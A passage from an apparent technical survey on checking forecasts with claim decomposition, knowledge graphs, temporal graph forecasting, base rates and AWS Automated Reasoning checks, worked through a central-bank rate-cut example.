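If the three events are independent, their joint probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. They probably aren't, since a slowing economy would make all three more likely, so the joint probability is likely to be higher. The range of possible values is wider with more events. With five events at 0.8 each, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and is 0.33 if they are independent.

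A checker that accepts every claim with a probability above 0.5 would accept all three steps. By the rule for lists, it would then accept the whole forecast, even though the forecast may have a probability of only 0.4. Coherence tests on sets of forecasts can detect a stated joint probability that lies outside the limits, but they cannot determine the right value inside them.

When a forecast gives each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps, the joint probability is the product of those probabilities. If the briefing gives inflation a 0.8 chance of falling, unemployment a 0.8 chance of rising if inflation falls, and the bank a 0.8 chance of cutting rates if both happen, the joint probability is exactly 0.512, with no need to assume independence. A splitter that drops the two conditions loses information needed to calculate this figure.

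### True premises and an unchecked conclusion

A splitter can turn the sentence "inflation has fallen for three months and unemployment is rising, so the bank will cut its rate in March" into two claims about the present and one forecast. In December, statistics can confirm the first two claims. But the word "so" means that the forecast follows from those claims, and confirming them doesn't show that it does.

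Whether the forecast then looks verified depends on how the checker combines its verdicts on the parts. GraphFC would not label the sentence "supported", because one part lacks support. In their test of a complete checker, Tran and colleagues gave each claim the verdict that most of its parts received. Under that rule, two true statements about the present would outnumber the forecast, and the checker would return "supported".

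In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) scored each part between 0 and 1 and accepted a claim if the harmonic mean of the scores (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals) was above 0.5. They avoided using the lowest score because a single mistake by the checker could then decide the verdict. Suppose the two premises score 0.95 each and the forecast scores 0.3. The harmonic mean is 3 / (1/0.95 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.3) = 0.55, so the checker accepts the claim. If the scores were probabilities, the chance that all three parts are true would be at most 0.3.

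Finer splitting can make this worse. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no clear endpoint, since a claim about a plastic bag ban in California can yield the claim that California exists. Claim (b) could become "the bank sets an interest rate", "the bank meets in March" and "the meeting will end in a cut". The bank's website would confirm the first two, and a majority rule would then support the forecast without any evidence about a cut. Too little splitting can also lead to support on weak evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the system sometimes treated a complex statement as a single unit and supported it on partial evidence.

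A splitter can write the missing step as a separate claim: "if inflation has fallen for three months and unemployment is rising, the bank will cut at its next meeting." Past decisions are evidence for or against this claim. If the bank has faced these conditions ten times and cut at the next meeting in seven of those cases, the record provides a rough probability of a cut in March, but it doesn't settle what the bank will do.

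This remedy works only if the writer states the forecast. A briefing could report falling inflation and rising unemployment under the heading "Outlook for March" and leave readers to conclude that a rate cut is coming. Every claim in it could be true, but the checker would never receive the forecast because the briefing only implies it. Kekatos and colleagues warn that splitting a sentence can preserve its truth and still lose what it suggests to readers.

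### Experiments on splitting

Hu and colleagues (2024) compared checking text whole with checking the parts produced by three splitters, using 782 Wikipedia and political claims and 580 chatbot answers. For each whole text or part, a program retrieved Wikipedia articles or search results, and one of three checkers judged whether the text or part was supported. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported claims, on which guessing scores 50%.

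Whether splitting improved accuracy depended on the checker. On Wikipedia claims, the splitter that produced the most parts raised the accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. On ChatGPT answers checked by GPT-4o-mini, VeriScore's splitter produced about five parts per answer and raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.3%, while the finest splitter produced nearly nine and lowered it to 57.9%.

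Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Small claims are easier to judge, but each split can distort the text and each search can return misleading evidence. They did not measure these two sources of error separately, but another experiment fits their explanation. The F1 score for single sentences fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five-sentence passages, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine.

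In one of their examples, an answer about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, ended by saying that the aircraft's success would depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. One splitter turned this statement about the future into the vague claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", and VeriScore dropped the statement.

*MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in accuracy when GPT-4 checked claims part by part instead of whole, at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions led the model towards side issues.

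In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) tried to measure the quality of a split directly, using three measures. Two of them, correctness and completeness, resemble the two conditions for preserving truth. The third, semantic entropy, rises with the number of distinct parts and is zero if the claim is left whole. Huang trained a splitter using the sum of all three as the reward, so a splitter that correctly left "if inflation falls, the bank will probably cut" whole would get no credit on the third measure.

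The scoring model may not detect a lost condition either. Huang trained it on summaries of 180 Wikipedia entries, using claims from elsewhere in the same material as examples of incorrect parts. Such claims are much easier to spot than a sentence that has lost its "if". The model was right 99% of the time on similar test data, but 72% of the time on a general test of whether one sentence implies another, where an existing model reached 94%.

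*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes a splitter that learns how finely to divide a claim. According to Tran and colleagues, the splitter is trained to maximize the checker's confidence. That goal suits claims about established facts, but the checker should be uncertain in December about a rate decision due in March.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, examined when splitting a claim helps to verify it. They split 399 Twitter rumours about breaking news into 1,169 parts and used news articles from within two days of each event as evidence. Human annotators gave each part a verdict and marked the passages that justified it. A language model then judged each whole claim.

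| What the model received | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Unsplit claim with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence and a human verdict | 0.587 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence and a human verdict | 0.627 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence but no verdict | 0.549 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence and a model's verdict | 0.596 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence and a model's verdict | 0.434 |

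The last two rows come from a smaller test set, so they are not fully comparable with the others. Splitting clearly improved on the unsplit claims only when each part had its own evidence and a human verdict. On a second dataset that had neither, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. A forecast's premises can have matched evidence and reliable verdicts, but the forecast itself cannot have a reliable verdict before the event.

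Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a model that abstains when unsure does less damage than one that guesses. That would matter for forecasts, but their evidence is thin. The model that abstained more often led to a final F1 of 0.584, with much more variation between runs, against 0.596 for the one that abstained less. They also left out rumours labelled "unverified" when testing whole claims, and those are the most like pending forecasts.

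Current splitters make few serious mistakes on ordinary text. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers about veterinary medicine, manually reviewed 120 splits and found problems in 11, five of which slightly changed the meaning. Correcting all 11 changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged across all 120. An average like this can still hide errors in splitting forecasts. Predictions were so rare in Full Fact's television data that a splitter could split every one incorrectly and still handle most sentences correctly.

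### Finding what can be checked now

Splitting is still useful for forecasts because it can isolate the premises that a checker can test today. Suppose the briefing gives this reason for claim (b): "Inflation fell to 2.1% in November, and the governor said last week that the bank would cut if inflation stayed near 2%, so it will probably cut the rate in March." A careful splitter could produce five parts.

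| Part | What would settle it | Status in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation fell to 2.1% in November | Official statistics | Can be checked |
| The governor said that the bank would cut if inflation stayed near 2% | Transcript of the speech | Can be checked |
| [Inflation will stay near 2% until the March meeting] | Later statistics | Pending |
| If inflation stays near 2%, the bank will probably cut in March | No single record, though past decisions are evidence | Open |
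| The bank will probably cut in March | The bank's announcement, scored together with other forecasts | Pending until March |

The first part names a month and a figure, so it is easier to check than "Inflation is falling" would be. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted way to formalize which period such a statement covers or which version of the data to check it against. The second part keeps the governor's name and the condition, so confirming it shows only what the governor said. The third part is in square brackets, as in Claimify, because the briefing never states it, but the briefing's argument depends on it.

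The checker should keep these verdicts separate. If the statistics office reports 3.1% for November, the briefing contains a factual error and its forecast has lost a stated reason. The forecast could still come true, because the bank might cut for another reason, such as a recession. Even if both checkable parts are true, the forecast stays pending. The checker can store the first four parts as reasons for the fifth and show each with its own status. When the January inflation figure arrives, weeks before the bank decides, the checker can update the third part and tell readers whether the argument for a cut still holds.

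## Looking claims up in knowledge graphs and databases

After a splitter separates the claims a checker can test in December from those that must wait, the checker links the names in each testable claim to entries in a knowledge graph or database. It then turns the claim into a triple or a query, retrieves the matching records and gives a verdict. These steps work well for claim (a), about the November decision, but produce no verdict on claim (b), about March.

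### Looking up a past decision

Entity linking matches each name in a claim to an entry in the store. "The central bank" could mean any country's, so the linker has to use the rest of the briefing to choose the right one and to work out which year's November meeting the claim refers to. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that links names to Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers edit, and from there to DBpedia, a graph of facts taken from Wikipedia. If the program finds no entry for a name, the graph search skips that name.

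The checker then maps the claim to triples or a query. In a graph, the two halves of claim (a) become (October meeting, rate set, 4%) and (November meeting, rate set, 4%). In a database, the checker can retrieve the rates before and after the November meeting from a single row. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that translated claims into SQL, the standard language for database queries. *ChronoFact* (Barik, Hsu and Lee) mentions a 2022 system that checked economic claims against time series in a similar way.

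A query can run without errors and still compute the wrong quantity. In an example from Law and colleagues, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of an online shop's users leave between adding an item to the cart and starting to pay. The figure is a share of all mobile visitors from South Africa, of whom 67.3% added an item and 36% went on to the checkout. A checker that divided by only those who added an item would get 31.3/67.3, or 47%, and would wrongly reject the chatbot's figure.

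Next, Kolli and colleagues' program retrieves the triples that have a linked entity as subject or object, scores each for relevance to the claim and keeps the best five. It does not translate the claim into a triple. This method is fast, but it reaches only one step from each entity. If the graph attaches the October rate to the October meeting, a search that starts from the bank and the November meeting will find that the October meeting came before the November one, but not what the rate was in October. The checker then can't determine whether the bank held its rate or changed it.

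*ClaimPKG* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025) describes a system that can follow longer routes. A small language model turns the claim into a sketch of a graph, with placeholders for entities that the claim does not name. For claim (a), the sketch might contain (November meeting, rate set, 4%), (November meeting, follows, unknown) and (unknown, rate set, 4%). The program then searches the real graph for entities that could fill the placeholder, and prefers those with similar links to more of the named entities. In this example, the October meeting fits. When Pham and colleagues switched off this part of the search, accuracy fell from 85% to 65%.

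Finally, a language model compares the claim with the retrieved triples. Both rates are 4%, so it should return "supported".

### Looking up a future decision

For claim (b), the linker finds the same bank. If the store lists the March meeting as a scheduled event, the lookup finds the meeting but no rate. It should then stop and return "not enough information".

If the store has no entry for the coming meeting, the linker may choose last year's March meeting instead. If the bank cut its rate then, the checker would find a cut in March and support the prediction with a record from the wrong year. ClaimPKG's design might encourage this mistake, because its small model can only write names of entities already in the graph, although it can also use a placeholder. Barik and colleagues describe a similar problem with past events. A claim that Israel attacked Hamas matches events in November 2023,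 January 2024 and August 2024, but only the August one fits the order of events in the rest of the claim.

When the system of Kolli and colleagues gets "not enough information" from the graph, it searches the web. A language model rewrites the claim as three to five search queries, and the program keeps the five most relevant snippets from up to 100 results. In December, these would probably be economists' forecasts and market commentary. They may be good evidence that a cut is likely, but the model has no label for "likely" and might choose "supported". Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes supporting or refuting evidence always exists and cannot explicitly signal when evidence is missing.

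A model can also guess when a search finds nothing. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, extracted 1,337 claims from AI-written news stories and had language models check them. They gave GPT-4 web search results for about half of the claims. With these results, GPT-4 left fewer claims without a verdict, but it made more wrong judgments as well as more right ones. Even when the search found nothing, it tried to judge the claim. Newer models may abstain more reliably, but a developer can avoid the risk by having the program, rather than the model, return "not enough information" whenever a lookup comes back empty.

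### What the test scores cover

Kolli and colleagues report an F1 of 0.93 on 1,000 claims from FEVER, after removing every claim labelled "not enough information", the label that claim (b) should get. With that label included, accuracy was 0.70. A language model without any evidence reached an F1 of 0.80 on the easier version, so it could judge many of these claims from its training data, which could not have included the outcome of a meeting that had not taken place.

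The team also re-examined 150 claims that FEVER labels "not enough information" but for which their system had found evidence. For over 70% of them, at least one of two human annotators considered the evidence sufficient, so the original search probably missed evidence on many of these claims. But the sample left out claims for which the system had found nothing, and the annotators' agreement was only moderate. The result is a weak reason to leave the label out of tests, and it doesn't justify leaving it out for forecasts, because nobody can look up their outcomes yet.

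Pham and colleagues tested ClaimPKG on 2,000 claims from FactKG, a dataset of roughly 108,000 claims about facts in DBpedia. Its best version was right 85.2% of the time, against 67.5% for the same large model without the graph. FactKG has only two labels, "supported" and "refuted", so the test could not show whether the system recognises a missing fact. On two other datasets, they scored only the claims that the system labelled "supported", at most 16% of the total. They left out the rest because they could not tell a false claim from a gap in DBpedia.

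The FactCheck benchmark works in the opposite direction, using language models to check knowledge graphs. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) asked models whether each of 13,530 triples from existing graph datasets was true. The models did well when researchers had created the false triples by altering correct ones. With web pages as evidence, GPT-4o mini reached an F1 of 0.91 for true triples and 0.90 for false ones. Naturally occurring errors in DBpedia were much harder to spot, and no single model got above 0.39 for false triples. Shami and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and four small open models, so today's best models may do better.

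None of these three tests has a category for predictions. Their labels come from text or triples that already existed, so a claim about an undecided event could appear only under "not enough information", if at all.

### Indirect paths through a graph

When no triple matches a claim, a checker can look for an indirect connection. For example, a graph may not record a politician's nationality but may record that she was born in Lyon and that Lyon is in France. This path from the politician to France is some evidence that she is French. Kekatos and colleagues list several path-based methods for turning such evidence into a score, including ones based on how short and specific the path is, which relations it passes through, or how much "flow" the graph could carry from subject to object if its edges were pipes.

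A path is only circumstantial evidence, since a person born in Lyon may not be French. A missing path is even weaker evidence, because the graph may lack her birthplace. Kekatos and colleagues point out that, under the open-world assumption, a missing path is not evidence that a claim is false, yet people routinely treat low scores as if it were. A low score is informative only if the graph is known to be complete for the relations that a path would use.

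Claim (b) could get a high path score because the graph may connect the bank to rate cuts through many past meetings. Those paths show that the bank sometimes cuts rates, but they would support a cut in April or May just as well. If the bank had never cut its rate, the graph would have no such paths, but the bank could still make its first cut in March.

### When a fact holds

Some graphs and databases give each fact a validity interval, the period during which it holds, so a checker can compare a claim about 2015 with the facts that held that year. Many graphs lack these dates, so researchers have trained models to predict them. An early system, TemporalFC (2023), predicted the single most plausible year for a triple. *RANGEFC*, by Qamar, Qudus and colleagues, instead predicts the first and last years in which the triple holds.

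The score for a predicted interval is the number of years it shares with the true interval, divided by the number of years the two cover together. For example, Barack Obama was US president from 2009 to 2017. A prediction of 2010 to 2016 shares seven years with that interval, and the two together cover nine, so the score is 7/9, or 0.78. On 13,405 test facts, RangeFC averaged 0.661, compared with 0.624 for a version of TemporalFC that the RangeFC team had adapted to predict both years. RangeFC's predicted end years were off by 21 years on average, and it did slightly worse than TemporalFC on political offices.

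Qamar and colleagues left out all facts without a start or end date. This removes many facts that are still true, such as who governs the central bank today. RangeFC would still give an end year for such a fact, but that year would be a forecast, so it could not confirm a briefing's claim that the governor will leave next year.

### When the store recorded it

A fact also has a recorded time, the time at which it entered the store. Database designers keep this separate from the time at which the fact holds. Suppose the invented country's store contains these four entries:

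| Fact | When it holds | When the store recorded it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank held its rate at 4% | November | November |
| Unemployment was 4.9% (first estimate) | November | December |
| Unemployment was 5.1% (revised) | November | February |
| The bank cut its rate to 3.75% | March | March |

If the briefing put November's unemployment at 4.9%, a checker would support the claim in December and refute it in February. Both verdicts are right for the data available at the time. A checker that records only the period when each fact holds, and not when the data became available, can't show why its verdict changed.

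Recorded time matters even more in tests of forecasts. Suppose a researcher tests a checker in June on the December briefing. The store now contains the March cut, so the checker looks up the answer and returns "supported" for claim (b). The researcher could mistake this lookup for an ability to verify predictions.

The researcher should use only what the store had recorded by the date of the claim, ideally from a copy saved at that time. Hiding all facts about dates after December would leave the revised unemployment figure visible, because it is about November, even though nobody had it in December. End dates can also leak the answer. If the store updates the old rate's entry to read "4%, until March", the entry begins before December but reveals that the rate changed in March. Even with a saved copy, a language model that reads it may have learned the outcome in training.

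Using sources from different dates can also make a correct answer look wrong. The DBpedia triples in the FactCheck benchmark come from the October 2015 version, and Shami and colleagues count a triple as true if that version supports it. The models read web pages collected much later. If a triple names a city's mayor in 2015 and the pages name a successor, a model that calls the triple false may be right about today but wrong according to the benchmark.

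### Forecasting missing triples

Researchers have also built systems that predict future triples. A temporal knowledge graph adds a time to each triple, which makes it a quadruple: (subject, relation, object, time). In temporal knowledge graph forecasting, a system receives the quadruples up to some date and a later quadruple with one entity missing, such as (central bank, rate decision, ?, March). It scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer and ranks the entities by score. The missing entity may be the subject or the object, as *Denoising the Future* (2026) explains.

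Many systems exploit the fact that events tend to recur. *Learning from History* (2020) gives economic crises and diplomatic activities as examples, and describes a model that can copy answers from the past. Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024), in *History Repeats Itself*, went further and tested repetition without a trained model. One of their scoring functions is

score = (sum of weights for the times when the fact held) / (sum of weights for all past times)

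where recent times get more weight. Their example uses the winners of the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league, from 2001 to 2009. The years are numbered 1 to 9, and the weight of year k is k/10, so the weights add up to 4.5. Bayern Munich won in years 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8. Its score for 2010 is therefore (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8)/4.5 = 0.51. Wolfsburg, the 2009 champion, scores 0.9/4.5 = 0.20, and Dortmund, which won only in 2002, scores 0.04. Bayern did win in 2010. In 2011 the title went to Dortmund, which still had the lowest score of any of these former champions.

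The usual measure of success is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + … + 1/rank_N)

If a system ranks the right answer first, second and tenth on three queries, its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. When several answers are correct for the same time, the evaluator removes the other correct answers before ranking the one being scored, so the system isn't penalized for placing another correct answer higher.

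Gastinger and colleagues combined the repetition score with a small contribution from how common each answer was overall, and compared this baseline with 11 published methods on five datasets. YAGO and WIKI contain general facts, while ICEWS and GDELT contain political and other events taken from news reports.

| Dataset | Time step | Test facts that had occurred before | MRR of repetition | MRR of best published method |
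| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YAGO | 1 year | 92.7% | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| WIKI | 1 year | 87.0% | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| GDELT | 15 minutes | 64.9% | 24.5% | 21.7% |
| ICEWS14 | 1 day | 52.4% | 37.2% | 47.4% |
| ICEWS18 | 1 day | 50.4% | 28.7% | 33.7% |

Predicting that past facts would repeat beat every published method on two datasets. This approach did best on YAGO because almost 93% of the test facts had also held the year before, as when a footballer stays at the same club. All the methods Gastinger and colleagues examined scored 20% or less on prize winners and deaths in YAGO. A high average score can therefore come mostly from facts that stay the same, but people often want a forecast because something may change.

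These tests also look only one step ahead. Before each query, the system receives everything up to the previous time step, which is a day earlier in ICEWS and 15 minutes earlier in GDELT. By contrast, a claim made in December about the March rate decision looks about three months ahead.

Newer methods have improved on the repetition baseline, but not on every dataset. *CountTRuCoLa* (2025), which learns rules from past events and estimates how reliable each one is, beat the baseline on seven of nine datasets. On GDELT, it beat the other trained models but not the baseline, perhaps because news coverage repeats events over short periods and these repeats are hard to separate from longer-term patterns.

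Work from 2026 still relies mainly on the same event data. *DyHist* (2026) and *CHE-TKG* (2026) both use three ICEWS datasets and GDELT. *CHE-TKG* leaves out YAGO and WIKI, the two datasets on which repetition scores above 80%, because their yearly steps are too coarse. New people and organisations are also a problem because they have little history to repeat. *Inductive Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Emerging Entities* (2026) counts 1,301 emerging entities in ICEWS14, or 18% of the total.

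### Why a high score is not a verification

A forecasting system that ranks "cut" first for March is making its own prediction, based only on past events. Its agreement with the briefing may be useful evidence, especially if it has a good record on similar questions, but a checker still needs the bank's announcement to find out whether both were right.

A high MRR also gives little information about how probable the top answer is. MRR depends only on the order of the answers, so Bayern would get the same credit with a score of 0.9 as with 0.51. The test queries come from events that did happen, so a system asked which country Germany will criticise on a certain day can assume that Germany will criticise some country. Claim (b) is harder to check because the bank might not cut at all, and a system can predict that outcome only if the graph includes "hold" as a possible answer.

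Developers also use prediction to fill gaps in knowledge graphs. If a program adds its top-ranked answer for March to the graph without marking it as predicted, a later lookup will find what appears to be a record of a rate cut. The checker would then treat that prediction as evidence for the briefing's forecast.

### What a store can supply for a prediction

Although a store cannot verify claim (b) in December, it can supply several kinds of evidence about it.

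Scheduled events are the closest thing to records of the future. *OntoTKGE* (2026) uses Wikidata facts with dates up to 2029. A stored date for the March meeting supports the claim that the bank plans to meet then, but it does not guarantee that the meeting will take place or show what the bank will decide. If no March meeting were scheduled, a cut would be much less likely, though the bank could call an emergency meeting.

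Stored records of present conditions can confirm a forecast's premises and correct its starting point. If the briefing predicted a cut from 4.25%, the stored rate of 4% would show that it started from the wrong figure.

A fixed fact in a store can sometimes refute part of a prediction. If the briefing stated that the bank would make its first ever cut in March, a record of an earlier cut would refute "first ever". The fact must be one that cannot change before March, so the current rate of 4% does not refute a forecast of 3.75%.

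Such checks can catch errors in forecasting systems too. Gastinger and colleagues found that one system suggested the Baseball Ground, a stadium, as a player for Derby County. Another system, when asked whom a person was married to, often named that same person. Formal rules about who can play for a club or marry whom would exclude both answers without any knowledge of the future.

### Base rates and the choice of comparison class

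A store can also supply a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in similar cases. To calculate one for claim (b), the checker selects a group of past meetings, counts those at which the rate afterwards was lower than before, and divides by the size of the group. The group is called the comparison class. Suppose the store contains 120 meetings from the past ten years:

| Comparison class | Meetings | Cuts | Base rate |
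| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meetings | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| March meetings | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Meetings that followed at least two holds in a row | 75 | 6 | 8% |
| Meetings after three months of falling inflation, with unemployment rising | 10 | 7 | 70% |

All four results are correct answers to their queries, but they range from 8% to 70%. A checker that accepted any forecast with a base rate above 50% would accept claim (b) under the last class and reject it under the other three.

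The last class seems the most relevant because it matches the reasons in the briefing, but it has only ten meetings. If the meetings were independent, seven cuts out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89% for the long-run rate, compared with about 10% to 22% for 18 cuts out of 120. Central banks often make several cuts in a row, so the ten meetings may come from only two or three periods, which would make the 70% even less certain. The class also describes conditions just before a meeting, so it applies to March only if inflation keeps falling and unemployment keeps rising until then.

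A broad class has more cases, but they may have little to do with the question. An example from Gastinger and colleagues shows this, perhaps unintentionally. To predict the 2010 club of the footballer Aitana Bonmatí, who does not appear in their small example store, they use the clubs of all players in the store. The only player in it is Marta, a Brazilian who spent four of the nine recorded years at Umeå IK in Sweden. Bonmatí therefore gets a score of 0.44 for Umeå, although in 2010 she was a 12-year-old in Spain.

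The right class depends on what causes the bank to cut its rate, which no query can determine because the store contains only the bank's past decisions and the conditions around them. Choosing the class before looking at the results helps, since someone who tries enough classes can usually find one that supports the forecast. The checker should also show the class and the counts, as in "seven cuts in ten meetings after three months of falling inflation, with unemployment rising". Law and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of detail helps readers. The 90 participants in their experiment tended to rate incorrect data claims as less accurate when shown the steps behind the figures than when shown program code or no explanation.

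## Testing claims with rule engines and logic solvers

When a lookup finds no matching record, a checker with formal rules can sometimes still test the claim, because many rules cover future cases as well as past ones. If a company gives parental leave to every full-time employee with more than 12 months' service, for example, the rule also applies next March. The checker translates the claim into a formula and gives it to a logic solver, which works out whether the formula follows from the rules. This can settle some claims about the future, but the result depends on assumptions that the solver cannot test.

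### How Automated Reasoning checks work

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a checker of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. Companies use it to test chatbots' answers against company policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works.

A company first uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models translate it into variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a parental-leave policy with three variables: isFullTime (true or false), tenureMonths (a whole number) and eligibleForParentalLeave (true or false). One rule connects them:

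if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

Each variable has a description in ordinary language, which helps the models match words to variables. If the description of tenureMonths is only "how long the employee has worked", the models may fail to convert "2 years" into 24 months.

When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and claims. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot says she is eligible. The premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true.

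Because a model can mistranslate, three models translate separately. A translation's confidence score is the share of the three models whose formulas have the same meaning, even if they are written differently. The company sets a threshold for this score, which by default requires all three to agree.

The solver then searches for two scenarios, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. A scenario is a set of values for the variables that fits both the rules and the premises.

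| Scenario with the claim true? | Scenario with the claim false? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Valid |
| No | Yes | Invalid |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| No | No | Impossible |

The claim that the employee with 18 months' service is eligible is "valid", because she is eligible in every scenario that fits the rule. "Satisfiable" means that the claim could be true or false, depending on something the premises leave open. "Impossible" means that the premises contradict the rules or each other, as when an employee claims to be both full-time and part-time. The service checks for contradictions first, because any claim follows logically from a contradiction and would otherwise count as valid.

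Three further results mean that the solver could not check the text. "Translation ambiguous" means that the models' agreement fell below the threshold, as might happen with "Can they take leave?" when it is unclear who "they" are. "Too complex" means that the text or the formulas exceeded the service's limits. "No translations" means that some or all of the text has no matching variables, as when someone asks an HR chatbot about the weather.

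A solver can find scenarios that people and language models miss. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says she can't afford it. With the 40% senior discount, a processing fee and tax, the price is $35.75, so the answer looks right, and two older Claude models approved it. But the park also sells $15 of credit for $9. Using the credit cuts her discount to 25% but lowers the total to $35.34, which she can afford. The solver found this scenario and returned "satisfiable".

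### Eligible in March, promoted next year

Suppose that in December a chatbot tells a full-time employee with ten months' service, "You will be eligible for parental leave in March." It tells a colleague with three months' service, "You will be eligible next month." The policy has a variable for length of service but none for the date, so the translator must choose which month's service to enter.

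The result also depends on the form of the rule. Under the rule as written, full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible, but others may be too. The table compares it with a stricter rule under which only these employees are eligible. The results follow from the published conditions, not from a test of the live service.

| Claim | Service entered | Rule as written | Stricter rule |
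| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Eligible in March" | 10 months (December) | Satisfiable | Invalid |
| "Eligible in March" | 13 months (March) | Valid | Valid |
| "Eligible next month" | 4 months (next month) | Satisfiable | Invalid |

The rule as written does not refute the colleague's claim, although the claim seems to contradict the policy. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* marks a similar claim, about an employee with three months' service, as invalid because it treats the policy as a requirement. Most people would read the policy that way too. The formula has to state this reading explicitly by adding a closed-world assumption, namely that there are no ways to qualify other than those in the rule. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, another chapter of the handbook gave leave to adoptive parents from their first day.

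Under the stricter rule, the solver can refute this prediction before next month arrives, because the colleague won't have more than 12 months' service then, whether or not he stays. This assumes that the company keeps its policy. AWS gives each published version of a policy a fixed number, so a verdict can at least include the number of the version used.

The claim about March, however, comes out "valid" only if the translator enters 13 months, which assumes that the employee will still work there full-time in March. Nobody has checked that assumption, and it doesn't appear in the result. An and colleagues list "implicit temporal scoping", where a text doesn't state the relevant time, as one cause of incorrect formulas.

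A better policy model would have separate variables for service in December, service in March and whether the employee still works full-time in March. The solver would then return "satisfiable" with two scenarios, one in which she stays and becomes eligible and one in which she leaves in January. Comparing them would reveal the missing assumption that she stays. The chatbot could then say, "You will be eligible in March if you still work here full-time", which follows from the rule. Estimating the chance that she will stay would require staff turnover data.

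The claim "You will be promoted next year" has no matching variable, so the result is "no translations". Adding a variable called promotedNextYear would change the result to "satisfiable", since no rule determines who gets promoted, but the new result would not indicate whether the promotion is likely.

The danger is greater when a chatbot combines the two claims, as in "You have 18 months' full-time service, so you qualify for parental leave, and you will be promoted next year." The service can return "valid" for the leave and "no translations" for the promotion. AWS warns that a valid result covers only the parts that the models translated. It gives the example of a student who says he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The service may find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

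The service also gives each answer an overall result, which is the worst of its individual results. The published ranking from worst to best is "translation ambiguous", "impossible", "invalid", "satisfiable" and "valid". It doesn't include "no translations", so an application that displays only the overall result might present the promotion as approved.

### Laws, definitions and regularities

Rules determine what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions will hold. How useful a rule is for a forecast depends on what kind of rule it is.

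Definitions are the safest rules to use because they hold in the future as well as the past. If a company forecasts revenue of $100 million, costs of $70 million and a profit of $40 million, a solver can reject the forecast before the results are known. Profit is revenue minus costs, so at least one of the three figures will turn out wrong, though the solver cannot determine which.

Laws and company policies are less certain, because a legislature can change a law and people can break one. If a law requires the central bank to publish its minutes within two weeks, a solver can derive the date by which the bank must publish them, but not whether it will.

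Written rules also have exceptions, often in another part of the document. An and colleagues tested an airline's refund policy under which passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated were not entitled to a refund. Under a later part of the policy, passengers were entitled to a refund if the airline had denied them boarding. The language models translated both statements as strict rules, so a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The service returned "impossible", and a person could fix the first rule by adding "unless the airline denied boarding".

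An empirical regularity, such as a pattern in the central bank's past decisions, is much harder to fix this way. Suppose the bank cut rates at seven of the ten meetings that followed falling inflation and rising unemployment, and a developer turns this record into a strict rule that the bank always cuts in those conditions. If the conditions still hold just before the March meeting, the solver will prove claim (b) and return "valid", even though the pattern held only 70% of the time. The rule contradicts the record of the other three meetings, so a checker that tested it against past decisions would find the problem.

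Some programs find such rules automatically. Kekatos and colleagues describe AMIE, which mines rules from incomplete knowledge graphs, and RuDiK, which also mines negative rules that help refute claims. A mined rule summarises the data it came from, so new data can contradict it unless it is also a definition or a law.

### Rules with exceptions

Default reasoning lets a rule apply unless the engine finds a reason to make an exception. Answer set programming, a form of logic programming that Kekatos and colleagues include in their review, supports such rules. A default for the central bank might read:

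the bank cuts in March if inflation has fallen for three months, unemployment is rising, and no exception is known

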